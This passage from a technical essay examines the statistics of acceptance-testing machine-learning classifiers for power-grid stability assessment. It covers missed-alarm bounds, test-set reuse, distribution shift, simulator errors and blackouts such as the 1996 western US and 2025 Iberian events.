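With no misses, the sum has a single term, and the bound on β solves (1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − β). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − β) is close to −β when β is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred insecure cases without a miss support a β of at most 1%, and 3,000 (2,995 by the exact formula) support 0.1%.

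Only insecure cases count towards β. At a prevalence of 1%, the operator has to simulate about 299,500 pairs to find 2,995 insecure ones. This takes 198 days if the simulations run one at a time, or two days if a hundred run in parallel. The secure cases still give a very precise estimate of α.

| Misses allowed | Insecure cases needed | Cases in all at 1% prevalence | Chance that a classifier with a β of 0.0005 passes |
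|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 299,500 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 629,000 | 39% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 1,696,000 | 77% |

The last column shows the drawback of the smallest test. A classifier with a β of 0.0005, half the allowed maximum, fails the no-miss test 78% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a classifier would need a β of about 0.000035. An operator that can run more simulations should therefore use a larger test that allows some misses.

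Whoever runs the test has to choose its size beforehand. Suppose they plan for 2,995 cases, see one miss, extend the test to 4,740 in the hope of no more, and extend it again to 6,290 after a second. A classifier with a β of exactly 0.001 then has a 9% chance of passing at some stage, instead of the 5% it would have in a test of fixed size. Drawing more pairs because the sample contained too few insecure cases does no harm, since that decision doesn't depend on how the classifier performed.

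### Two published tests, reread

In *Data-Driven Security Assessment of the Electric Power System*, Meghdadi, Tack and Liebman (2020) trained a small neural network to predict whether a nine-bus test grid would stay stable after a fault on its most critical line. The network misclassified four of 699 held-out scenarios, an error rate of 0.57%.

Of the 699 scenarios, only the 198 unstable ones can be used to estimate β. The overall error rate doesn't show how many of the four mistakes were missed alarms. If none were, the upper bound on β is 1.5%, the same as for a perfect score on all 699 scenarios. If all four were, the observed β is 2.0% and the upper bound is 4.6%. Even the 1.5% bound is fifteen times the example operator's limit. The network's true β may well be below 1.5%, but 198 unstable scenarios are too few to show it.

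*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger test for a hypothetical component that recognises stop signs. The component may miss at most 0.2% of signs, and the test must show this with 99.99% confidence instead of 95%. The test set has 100,000 images, all with a stop sign, because images without one provide no evidence about missed signs. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, and a component must miss fewer than 149 to pass.

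A test of only 4,601 images without a miss would support the same claim, with 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.2%. But a component with a true rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would pass that test only 1% of the time, while it would almost always pass the larger one. The extra 95,000 images make the developer much less likely to have a good component rejected.

### When 2,995 cases are worth fewer

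The binomial formula treats every case as independent. On a grid, insecure cases tend to come in groups, because a heavily loaded grid may be insecure against many different faults. The operator's average of one insecure pair per state could mean that nine states in ten have none and the tenth has ten. If the classifier misjudges a state with ten insecure pairs, it will probably miss several of them.

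Let ρ be the correlation between misses in the same state. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the classifier always misses either all of them or none. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they divide the sample size by

1 + (g − 1)ρ

where g is the number of cases in each group. With ten insecure contingencies per state and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 2,995 cases are then worth about 545 independent ones, and the bound after a test without misses rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. Getting it back to 0.1% would take about 16,500 insecure cases.

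This divisor is a rule of thumb derived from the variance of an average, and it is only approximate for a count of zero. If β varies between states according to a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is 0.34%, and if ρ is 1, the bound is 1%. The operator also cannot measure ρ from a test without misses, because such a test contains no information on whether misses cluster. It is better to avoid the problem by drawing pairs at random from the whole year instead of simulating all 100 contingencies for each chosen state.

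Drawing test states at random doesn't remove the similarity between neighbouring states. A week of hot weather produces 672 states, and many will give the classifier similar inputs. If only states from different days count as independent, a year of records supplies at most 365, and the bound can't fall below 0.8%. Collecting 2,995 days would take more than eight years. Synthetic states can make up the shortfall, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

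Using a test set more than once also weakens the evidence. A developer might train 100 classifiers, run them all on the same 2,995 cases and install one that missed none. If all 100 have a β of exactly 0.001, about five will pass by luck. To hold the chance of any lucky pass to 5%, the developer can allow each classifier only a 0.05% chance, which requires about 7,600 insecure cases without a miss (ln 0.0005 / ln 0.999). This correction is valid however similar the classifiers are. The developer could use a smaller test set by choosing the best classifier on other data and running only that one on 2,995 fresh cases.

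Retraining after a failed test and testing again on the same cases also counts as reuse. If the developer may submit up to ten versions in turn and learns only that each one failed, correcting for ten models raises the requirement to about 5,300 cases. If the developer sees which cases the classifier missed and trains on them, that correction no longer holds and the operator needs a new test set.

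### Bounds from the training data

The correction for 100 candidates could be extended to bound the error without a test set. Training chooses one classifier from an enormous number of candidates, so a bound that holds for all of them at once also holds for the chosen one, even when the bound is computed from the training data. Such generalisation bounds would let the developer use every labelled case for training.

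The large number of candidates makes this difficult. A network with 100,000 32-bit parameters can take 2^3,200,000 different forms. If the developer corrects for that many candidates in the same way as for 100, bounding β at 0.001 requires about 2.2 billion insecure training cases with no misses.

More refined theory replaces the count of candidates with a measure of the model's flexibility. One such measure is the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of cases that a model can fit whatever their labels are. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from an aviation, rail and car industry working group, give a bound in which the gap between training error and true error shrinks as

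√(VC / N)

plus a smaller term for the confidence level, where N is the number of training cases. For a VC dimension of 100,000 and a gap of 0.00001, N has to be about 10¹⁵. The example operator would need a gap of about that size, because at a prevalence of 1% it takes an overall error of 0.00001 to guarantee a β of 0.001. At 57 seconds each, simulating that many cases one after another would take 1.8 billion years. Delseny and colleagues consider the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice.

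These bounds are so loose because they also have to cover networks that memorise the training cases and fail on everything else. A held-out test covers only one classifier, fixed before the test began. Its bound also shrinks faster with more data. If there are no misses, doubling the number of test cases halves the bound, whereas halving √(VC / N) takes four times the data.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed basing safety verification on generalisation bounds, with developers adding training data until the bound is low enough. They conceded that a promising recent bound was still orders of magnitude away from the measured error, though it ranked models in roughly the right order and could help choose between them. They also noted that adding hand-picked difficult cases, as grid developers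 routinely do, may break the assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Tighter bounds would be valuable in fields where labels are scarce, but grid operators have less need of them because they can generate a fresh test set in a couple of days.

Delseny and colleagues go further and describe the link between errors on a dataset and errors in reality as an open question. Their example is a pedestrian detector that misses one pedestrian in a test of a million. If the pedestrians in the test are a random sample of those the car will meet, this result gives an upper bound of 4.7 in a million on the miss rate on the road. It remains an open question whether they are such a sample.

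### Searching for rare instabilities

In a random sample, 99 out of 100 simulations are of secure cases. Importance sampling, which developers already use to build training databases, can increase the share of insecure ones. An operator who uses it for a test also has to weight each result by how often such a case occurs in operation relative to the test.

Suppose that 10% of the operator's states are stressed and contain 90% of the insecure cases, while the other 90% are calm and contain the rest. The operator simulates 30,000 pairs from each group and finds about 2,700 insecure cases in the stressed states and 33 in the calm ones. A plain random sample of 60,000 pairs would have found only about 600. But the 33 calm cases represent a tenth of all insecure cases, so each must be given nine times the weight of a stressed one. Even if the classifier misses no insecure cases in the test, its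 true miss rate in calm states could be as high as 9%, which makes the bound on β 0.9%.

Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 300 insecure cases from calm states, and finding those would take 270,000 simulations. Adding the 30,000 simulations for stressed states brings the total to 300,000, about as many as without importance sampling. The method saves simulations only if engineers know something in advance, such as a physical reason why calm states cannot be insecure, or accept an estimate that assumes most misses occur in stressed states.

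Active learning uses the results so far to choose the next simulation. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) combines it with Kriging, a regression method that predicts a value at any point and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Here the predicted value is the stability margin, which is the longest fault the grid could survive minus the actual length of the fault. A negative margin means instability. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the margin shows how close a stable case came to failing, so the search can move towards unstable states before it has found any.

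They started with 50 simulated states and a pool of 100,000 unsimulated ones. In each round, the model predicted the margin for every state in the pool, and they simulated the ten whose predicted margins had the smallest absolute value relative to their uncertainty. These states lie near the stability limit or where the model has little data. The search ended when the estimated share of unstable states had varied by no more than 2% over five rounds, or after 40 rounds.

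Liu and colleagues tested this search on ten contingencies in test grids of 59 and 240 buses, and checked the results against simulations of all 100,000 states. The search needed between 190 and 440 simulations per contingency. For the six contingencies where under 1% of states were unstable, it identified between 74% and 100% of the unstable states. In the case that took 440 simulations, simulating 440 randomly chosen states would have found about two of the roughly 400 unstable ones.

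This is efficient as a search, but a model that misses up to 26% of unstable states can't replace the simulator as the source of labels in an acceptance test. The 100% result is also weaker than it looks. It covers only about 80 unstable states, and even a proper held-out test of that size would give an upper bound of nearly 4% on the miss rate. The 80 states weren't properly held out, because the researchers had drawn 140 training states from the same pool. Some of the 80 may have been among those 140, and a Kriging model reproduces its training data exactly.

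Liu and colleagues also show that a model can get the total right while misclassifying individual states. For the two rarest contingencies on the smaller grid, an ordinary neural network estimated the share of unstable states about as well as the Kriging model. The network missed about 40% of the unstable states, but its false alarms offset these misses in the total.

An operator could look for reasons to reject a classifier by using active learning to select states, simulating them, and checking whether the classifier labels them correctly. A classifier that mislabels many of these states may not be worth a full test. If it labels them all correctly, the result still does not bound β, because the search may have missed the same pockets of instability as the classifier.

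### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to meet a limit on failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the limit for civil airliners, which is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

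If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/λ, which is the rule of three again. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system has to run without a failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* from a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

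Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In the experiment they used, a program's failure probability had fallen below 0.001 per input after six fixes. A simple trend line predicted that the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would alone take hundreds of thousands of years. They explain that progress slows because testing exposes the most frequent faults first, so each further fix improves reliability less. In one command and control system, the mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can rule that out.

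Another shortcut is to run several versions and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli reject this because nobody can show by experiment, at such low rates, that the versions fail independently. The same objection applies to the grid. Two classifiers that each miss 3.2% of insecure cases would jointly miss 0.1% if their misses were independent. To confirm the 0.1% rate without assuming independence, the operator would still need to test both classifiers on 2,995 insecure cases and find that at least one raises the alarm in every case.

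The example operator's target of one unforeseen instability in 10,000 years is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, well inside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. Demonstrating it by running the grid would take 30,000 years. The operator can manage with 2,995 cases because faults strike insecure cases only once in ten years, so the classifier only has to reduce that rate by a factor of a thousand. A simulator can also label a case in 57 seconds, while the real grid would take a decade to produce one.

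Butler and Finelli allow for this in their calculations. If each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test a system that receives one input a month to Butler and Finelli's standard in 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The grid classifier is closer to the slow system if the assumed fault frequency and prevalence are correct and the simulator is accurate, but the 2,995 cases don't test those assumptions.

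Opinions differ on how much this kind of testing can achieve. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A classifier that engineers can check against a simulator seems a good candidate for quantification.

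### Adding what engineers already believe

With a 95% confidence bound, the no-miss test rejects about 95% of classifiers whose β is just above the limit of 0.001. The probability that an accepted classifier is good enough also depends on what developers submit, and it can be well below 95%. Suppose they submit 1,000 classifiers, 100 with a β of 0.0001 and 900 with a β just above 0.001. About 74 of the good ones and 45 of the bad ones would pass, so 38% of the accepted classifiers would be over the limit.

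Bayesian inference takes this into account. An assessor states how probable each value of β seemed before the test (the prior), then updates it with the results. One objection is that hardly anyone can justify a complete probability distribution for β. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) still expect expert judgement to remain part of such arguments, because much of the uncertainty comes from what people don't know.

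Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the expert. In one version, the expert states only a confidence θ that β is at most some low value ε, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. If the operator wants to show that β is at most b, the worst case puts all the "good" probability at exactly ε and all the rest just above b, where a bad classifier is likeliest to slip through. After n insecure cases without a miss, the confidence that β is at most b is then at least

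θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at 0.0001 and b at 0.001, the operator needs these numbers of cases to reach 95%:

| Prior confidence that β is at most 0.0001 | Insecure cases needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

This test is shorter than the ordinary one only if the expert is at least 56% sure that the classifier is ten times better than necessary. If the expert is less sure, the test is longer, because passing it supports a stronger conclusion, that this particular classifier has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

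The same reasoning partly helps with the problem of needing 340,000 years. If an expert is 90% sure that a flight control program contains no dangerous fault, 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour still takes an impractical 85,000 years or so without a failure. But ten years without a failure can support a smaller claim. In the worst case, a program that does contain a dangerous fault has about an even chance of surviving each decade, because a much worse program would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably survive the next decade too. The chance of a failure in the next ten years is then at most 2.6%. This can support a cautious extension of service, but it falls far short of showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

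This reply depends on a real chance that the program has no dangerous faults, which is conceivable for short, simple software. But nobody expects a learned classifier to catch every insecure case, so the operator would have to rely on a prior like those in the table.

The 90% row would be hard to defend, because the expert would have to be 90% sure that a new classifier is 250 times better than a β of 2.5%, the lower of the two medians that Huang and colleagues reported. If experts who claim 90% confidence are right only half the time, a test of 830 cases leaves a worst-case confidence of 68% instead of 95%. The prior must also rest on evidence other than the test, or the operator will count the same cases twice.

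*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests a source for such a prior. It estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input by combining a model of which inputs occur in operation with checks on whether small changes to an input alter the label. On a grid, an engineer could vary the loads slightly around a simulated state and see whether the label changes. But a classifier can give the same wrong label across a whole region, so a stable label is evidence of a low β only near states where the classifier's label matches the simulator's.

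## Whether the test cases match real operation

If a classifier misses none of 2,995 insecure test cases, the result supports a β of at most 0.1% for the test's mix of cases, assuming the simulator labeled them correctly. The operator needs to know how the classifier will perform on the cases that arise in the control room, and what the real grid would do in them. The mix of cases in operation may differ from the mix in the test (distribution shift), and the real outcome of a case may differ from the simulated one (the simulator gap). A larger test with the same mix and the same simulator would not measure either difference.

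### How much a shift can raise the missed-alarm rate

Suppose the operator sorts its insecure cases into kinds, for instance by season, type of fault and which lines are out of service. Let pᵢ be the share of kind i among the insecure cases in the test, qᵢ its share in operation, and bᵢ the share of that kind that the classifier misses. Then

β in the test = Σ pᵢbᵢ

β in operation = Σ qᵢbᵢ

If no kind is more than w times as common in operation as in the test, each qᵢ is at most w × pᵢ, and the second sum is at most w times the first. If w is 5, a bound of 0.1% from the test becomes 0.5% in operation. β rises fivefold only if all the misses fall in the kinds that became five times as common, but the operator can't rule this out from the total. To keep the bound at 0.1% in operation, the operator could show that β is at most 0.02% in the test, which takes about 15,000 insecure cases without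 a miss.

This doesn't work for a kind of case that the test leaves out, because its share of the test is zero, so no finite w covers it. The classifier might miss every such case. If 1% of the insecure cases in operation come from conditions absent from the test, and the other 99% match the test, the guaranteed bound on the miss rate is 1% + 99% × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. Even if the classifier made no errors on an infinitely large test, the bound would still be 1%.

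For the example operator, the tolerable 0.1% is 35 insecure pairs a year out of 35,040. If an unplanned outage leaves the grid with five insecure pairs per state instead of one, the operator encounters 35 in an hour and three-quarters, so a single afternoon in a configuration that nobody simulated could use up the year's allowance.

The operator can estimate from its own logs how often new conditions turn up. Under a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind appeared only once. If 11 of last year's 365 days had a network configuration that occurred on no other day, the chance that tomorrow's configuration is new is about 11 in 365, or 3%. This assumes tomorrow is like a random day from last year, which stops being true when the operator commissions a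 new line.

The bound with w also assumes that the classifier misses the same share of each kind in operation as in the test. A simulation in Nath, Sen Biswas and Pal (2019), *Application of Machine Learning for Online Dynamic Security Assessment*, shows how this could fail. They replaced a conventional generator on a 118-bus test grid with solar panels and applied the same two faults. The voltage at one bus no longer recovered, as it had with the generator. A classifier that takes in loads, power injections and voltages might receive almost the same numbers in both cases, since none of these inputs shows whether a spinning machine or an inverter supplies the power. It would then give the same output even though the correct label had changed. To keep the bound valid, the operator would have to treat the grid with panels as a separate kind.

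### Weighting the test to match operation

The mix of states in a grid database is usually far from the mix in operation, because developers draw extra states from near the stability limit, where a classifier learns most. *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge, 2024) describes one way to do this. The method first discards regions where a mathematical certificate proves that the grid could not operate at all, then finds the boundary between secure and insecure states in what remains and draws more samples close to it.

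Nath and colleagues' summer database contained 4,800 cases, of which 1,780 (37%) were insecure. Some of their contingencies opened as many as six lines at once, which is far more severe than N-1.

β doesn't depend on how common insecure cases are, but it does depend on which insecure cases the test includes. Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary, so a test full of borderline cases tends to overstate β. A test can also be too easy. In *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated short circuits lasting between 5 and 20 cycles of the alternating current. Working protection on a high-voltage line usually clears a fault near the lower end of that range. Many of the longest faults probably cause violent instabilities that any classifier would recognise, and if they dominate the test, β looks lower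 than it would be for faults of normal length.

Testers can match test cases to real operation by using an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong and colleagues argue that a reliability assessment has to include one explicitly, because reliability depends on how people use the software.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the correction with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and weighting either tester's cat and dog results in that ratio gives 90.7%. Without the weights, both testers' figures are wrong for a customer in Germany, even though both measured correctly.

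Weighting reduces precision, as it does with importance sampling. Suppose the example operator tests 1,500 insecure cases with all lines in service and 1,500 with a line out, and the classifier misses none. In operation, 90% of insecure cases occur with all lines in service, which is 1.8 times their share of the test. The bound is therefore 0.18%, compared with 0.1% if the 3,000 cases had been in operational proportions.

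The weights can also be wrong. Suppose the classifier misses 0.02% of insecure cases with all lines in service and 0.8% of those with a line out. If line-out cases make up 10% of insecure cases, β is just under 0.1% and the classifier passes. A year of heavy maintenance could raise that share to 30%, which would raise β to 0.25% without any change to the classifier. The operator's response to alarms also changes the mix.

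Building a profile is hard because the conditions depend on each other. If high winds blow 10% of the time and a line is out 5% of the time, an operator who assumes independence expects both together 0.5% of the time. If a line is out during 20% of windy hours, the true figure is 2%, so the profile is wrong by a factor of four for the states most likely to be insecure. In Wiesbrock's method, developed with automatic train operation as its example, engineers specify the overall frequency of each condition and a function for each dependency. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, so engineers don't have to write them all out, but they still have to know which dependencies exist.

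Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating the probability of safe behaviour separately for each situation, such as rain with high wind at night, and weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs. New results from operation update only the estimates for situations they could have come from. The method also tracks how much of each estimate rests on evidence. Without any evidence, the estimate is whatever the engineer initially assumed. If that was 50%, a situation that occurs 1% of the time adds half a percentage point to the estimated failure rate, whereas assuming the system always fails there would add a full point. Unlike a single overall rate, the method makes situations without data easy to find. But it assumes a roughly constant failure probability within each situation, so engineers have to divide the conditions finely enough for that to hold and coarsely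 enough to have data for each.

An operator that doesn't trust its profile could require a β of at most 0.1% for each kind separately. The weights then wouldn't matter, as long as the list of kinds is complete. With 20 kinds, this takes 59,900 insecure cases without a miss, which requires about six million simulations at a prevalence of 1%. Running them a hundred at a time would take 40 days.

### Changed networks and imperfect measurements

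Yang and colleagues tested how well a classifier works on a power network it was not trained on. The classifier uses half a second of voltage measurements from before, during and after a fault, so it is a tool for emergency action, like Shen and colleagues' system. They trained it on simulated cases from a grid's original network, then tested it on new cases from the same grid with some equipment removed. They report accuracy and a separate rate for unstable cases, which the published counts suggest is recall. If so, β is one minus that rate.

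| Test grid and change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy once adapted | β before | β after | β once adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, one bus and its three lines removed | 98.2% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 1.7% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| 162 buses, three elements removed | 98.6% | 83.9% | 98.5% | 1.1% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Model of the Nordic grid, two elements removed | 98.0% | 81.9% | 97.8% | 2.0% | 21.7% | 2.2% |

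A change in load had a similar effect. The training cases for the 39-bus grid had loads between 80% and 120% of normal, and accuracy fell to 89.5% when Yang and colleagues raised every load to 130%.

β rose more than tenfold after the Nordic model, which has 69 lines, lost two elements. Real grids run with lines out for maintenance all the time. If a tenth of all insecure cases came from the reduced network and the rest from the original one, overall β would be 4.0%, about twice its value in a test on the original network alone.

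Domain adaptation, the technique behind the recovered figures, trains the classifier on old and new cases together. The training penalises wrong labels and any difference between the statistical distributions of the old and new cases in the classifier's internal representation. This second penalty pushes the classifier towards features that mean the same thing in both conditions. Yang and colleagues apply it to all cases together and also within the stable and unstable classes, and they use a measure of difference that is less affected by the extreme values common after severe faults. Simply continuing to train on the new cases also raised accuracy on the changed network, but the classifier got steadily worse on the original one, which would matter as soon as the missing line came back into service.

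Adaptation still needs simulated cases from the changed network, 800 for the 39-bus grid and 1,000 for each of the other two. The method needed 645 cases and 41 minutes, mostly for simulation, to get back to 96% accuracy on the 39-bus grid. Training a new classifier from scratch took 8,600 cases and more than eight hours. Each simulation of the French grid takes 57 seconds, so 645 would take about ten hours in sequence, or six minutes with a hundred running in parallel.

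So an operator with enough computers can adapt a classifier quickly, but proving that the adapted classifier is good enough takes much longer. It is a new classifier and needs its own test of 2,995 insecure cases without a miss. Even if the outage had raised prevalence to 5%, finding that many insecure cases would take 59,900 simulations. With a hundred running in parallel, that is nine and a half hours, and many outages would be over by then. None of the adapted classifiers in the table would pass this test, since the best one misses 1.5% of insecure cases.

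The operator also has to notice when the network has changed enough to affect the classifier's accuracy. Za'ter and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier on 22 versions of a 68-bus network, 21 of which had appeared in training. Most of the classifiers did far worse on the unseen version than on any other. The researchers therefore added an index that measures how much a new network's structure differs from those in the training data, with retraining required when the average difference exceeds 16. They chose that threshold by trial on this one grid, using a single unseen version selected because it was very different. The index catches large changes, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it catches moderate ones.

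Measurement error is another source of shift, because developers train on exact values from a simulator while the control room works with instruments that are slightly off. Nath and colleagues added realistic errors to their simulated measurements, including voltage angle errors of up to three degrees from the transformers and cables that connect the instruments. On clean data, random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) were the most accurate of four methods. With the errors added, random forests and single decision trees became substantially less accurate, and support vector machines performed best. A developer who chose the most accurate method on clean data would have picked one of the two whose accuracy fell most.

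Za'ter and colleagues also tried corrupted data. The F2 score, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight, fell by about 0.2 for decision trees and similar methods, by 0.14 to 0.17 for ordinary neural networks, and by only 0.03 for networks that first compress their inputs. But they computed the data errors to mislead a classifier as much as possible, so the drops resemble the effect of an attack more than that of a faulty instrument. F2 is also only a rough measure of missed alarms. A score of 0.95, roughly what their best method averaged on clean data, is compatible with any missed-alarm rate β between zero and 6%.

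### Errors the classifier inherits from the simulator

In all these experiments a simulator supplied the correct answers. Yang and colleagues leave the gap between simulated and measured conditions to future work.

Consider every case in which the real grid would lose stability. When the classifier labels one of them secure, either the simulator labels it secure too, or the simulator labels it insecure and the classifier disagrees. Therefore

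real β ≤ s + m

where s is the share of real instabilities that the simulator labels secure, and m is the share that the simulator labels insecure but the classifier passes. The real β can be lower than this sum because the classifier may raise an alarm on a case that the simulator wrongly labels secure. That would be luck, since developers train the classifier to reproduce the simulator's labels, and a good one will usually reproduce the wrong ones as well.

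The held-out test provides information about m but not about s. It measures the share of simulated instabilities that the classifier passes, and some of these would not happen on the real grid, so the measured rate can differ from m. If only half of the simulated instabilities would happen on the real grid and all the misses fall in that half, the miss rate for that half is twice the measured rate.

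Suppose the simulator labels 2% of real instabilities secure and the classifier adds the permitted 0.1%. The real β is then up to 2.1%, and the example operator can expect an unforeseen instability about every 480 years instead of every 10,000. Cutting the classifier's error rate tenfold would lengthen this to only about 500 years. Improving the simulation models would be a better investment, but the operator would only know that if it knew s.

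It is fair not to count the simulator's errors against the classifier when choosing between the two. An operator that simulates every pair is already exposed to s, and replacing most of those simulations with a classifier adds only m. This reasoning is less convincing if the operator also relaxes its static limits, because the grid then spends more time in states where preventing a blackout depends entirely on the simulator's labels.

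Developers can reduce s by labelling cases cautiously, for example by simulating each fault as lasting 20% longer than it should. More secure cases are then labelled insecure, which increases false alarms. The margin helps when the simulator models the right mechanism with slightly wrong numbers, but much less when it omits the mechanism, which has happened several times.

### Instabilities that grid models missed

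On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four islands and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Recorded power flows between regions oscillated more and more widely until the grid separated. When engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal transmission operator in the northwest, simulated the event with the standard models, the oscillations died away and the grid stayed intact. They could reproduce the collapse only after changing several models, including those for a large direct-current link, turbine governors, and motor loads. A classifier trained on the original simulations would have learned to label that state secure, and a held-out test with labels from the same simulator would have counted that label as correct.

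In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on high-voltage lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation. Many of the solar inverters had calculated a very low frequency from the briefly distorted voltage and disconnected, although the grid's actual frequency had hardly changed. Standard planning simulators represent the voltage as a smooth wave, so they can't reproduce the distortion that made the inverters disconnect. Faults near Odessa, Texas, cut solar output by about 1,100 megawatts in May 2021 and about 1,700 in June 2022, again partly through mechanisms that the usual models left out.

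More recently, the missing behaviour has been on the demand side. In July 2024, a series of faults on one line in northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of load. Some of their backup supplies count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switch the data centre to its own power and keep it there. A simulation of a single fault contains only one dip, so it would not trigger the switch.

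NERC's agenda papers for an April meeting, *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), refer to numerous similar load losses since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, none of which planning studies had predicted. Several exceeded 1,000 megawatts, according to *Inside NERC's Level 3 Alert on data center loads*, by the consultancy Carbon Direct. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), only its third alert at the highest level. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the load reductions and oscillations happen within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond.

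Much of the alert is about models. The draft that went to NERC's board asks planners to represent computing load separately from other industrial load, with a model that can disconnect and reconnect as the electronics do. It also asks them to include the relays that would cut a data centre off in their models, and to look for contingencies in which many data centres drop out together. Grid companies had mostly relied on their experience with traditional loads. The alert doesn't oblige them to act, though they had to report on their progress by August. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) dates the review of the July 2024 incident to July 2025, and the alert came 22 months after the incident. A classifier trained during those 22 months would probably have learned from simulations in which data centres stay connected.

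In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of an expert panel's official investigation into the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose. It does not list inaccurate models as a cause. The panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), mentions modelling once, among the recommendations on oscillations. It would therefore be wrong to cite the blackout as a proven failure of simulation.

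Some of the findings would still concern anyone who labels cases with a simulator. Many generator protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A simulator that uses the required settings would keep such generators connected at voltages where the real ones tripped. The first major loss, 355 megawatts around Granada, came 24 seconds before Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Huang and colleagues simulated each event for 12 seconds after a short circuit, so a cascade like this one would have fallen outside both their time window and their list of faults.

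EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. A test set from earlier operation might not have contained a comparable state, and the classifier would then have been untested in that state even with a perfect simulator.

### Comparing simulators with recorded disturbances

Engineers validate a grid simulator by reproducing a recorded disturbance. They set the simulator to the state of the grid just before the disturbance, apply the same sequence of faults and switching, and compare the simulated voltages, frequencies and power flows with the recordings. If they differ, the engineers look for the component responsible. One common method feeds the recorded voltage and frequency at a power station into the model of that station alone and checks whether it produces the recorded output.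 Any mismatch must then come from the station's model or the recording, because the rest of the grid is not simulated.

NERC's standard MOD-033 requires planners to compare their system-wide model with a local disturbance about once every two years, or later if no suitable disturbance occurs. Recordings can be missing even for major events. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, investigators of the Iberian blackout had too few phasor measurement units, which take synchronised readings many times a second, to fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded it. NERC's alert asks transmission owners to install fault recorders at data centres for the same reason.

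After a decade of perfect recordings, the example operator has about 99 faults that the grid survived and one that it did not. If the simulator labels that one correctly, the 95% upper bound on s is 95%. A hundred similar operators could pool their records and lower the bound to about 3%, provided that their simulators were equally good and labelled every instability correctly. Working alone, the operator would need 30,000 years to lower it to 0.1%, the same time it would need to test the classifier on the real grid.

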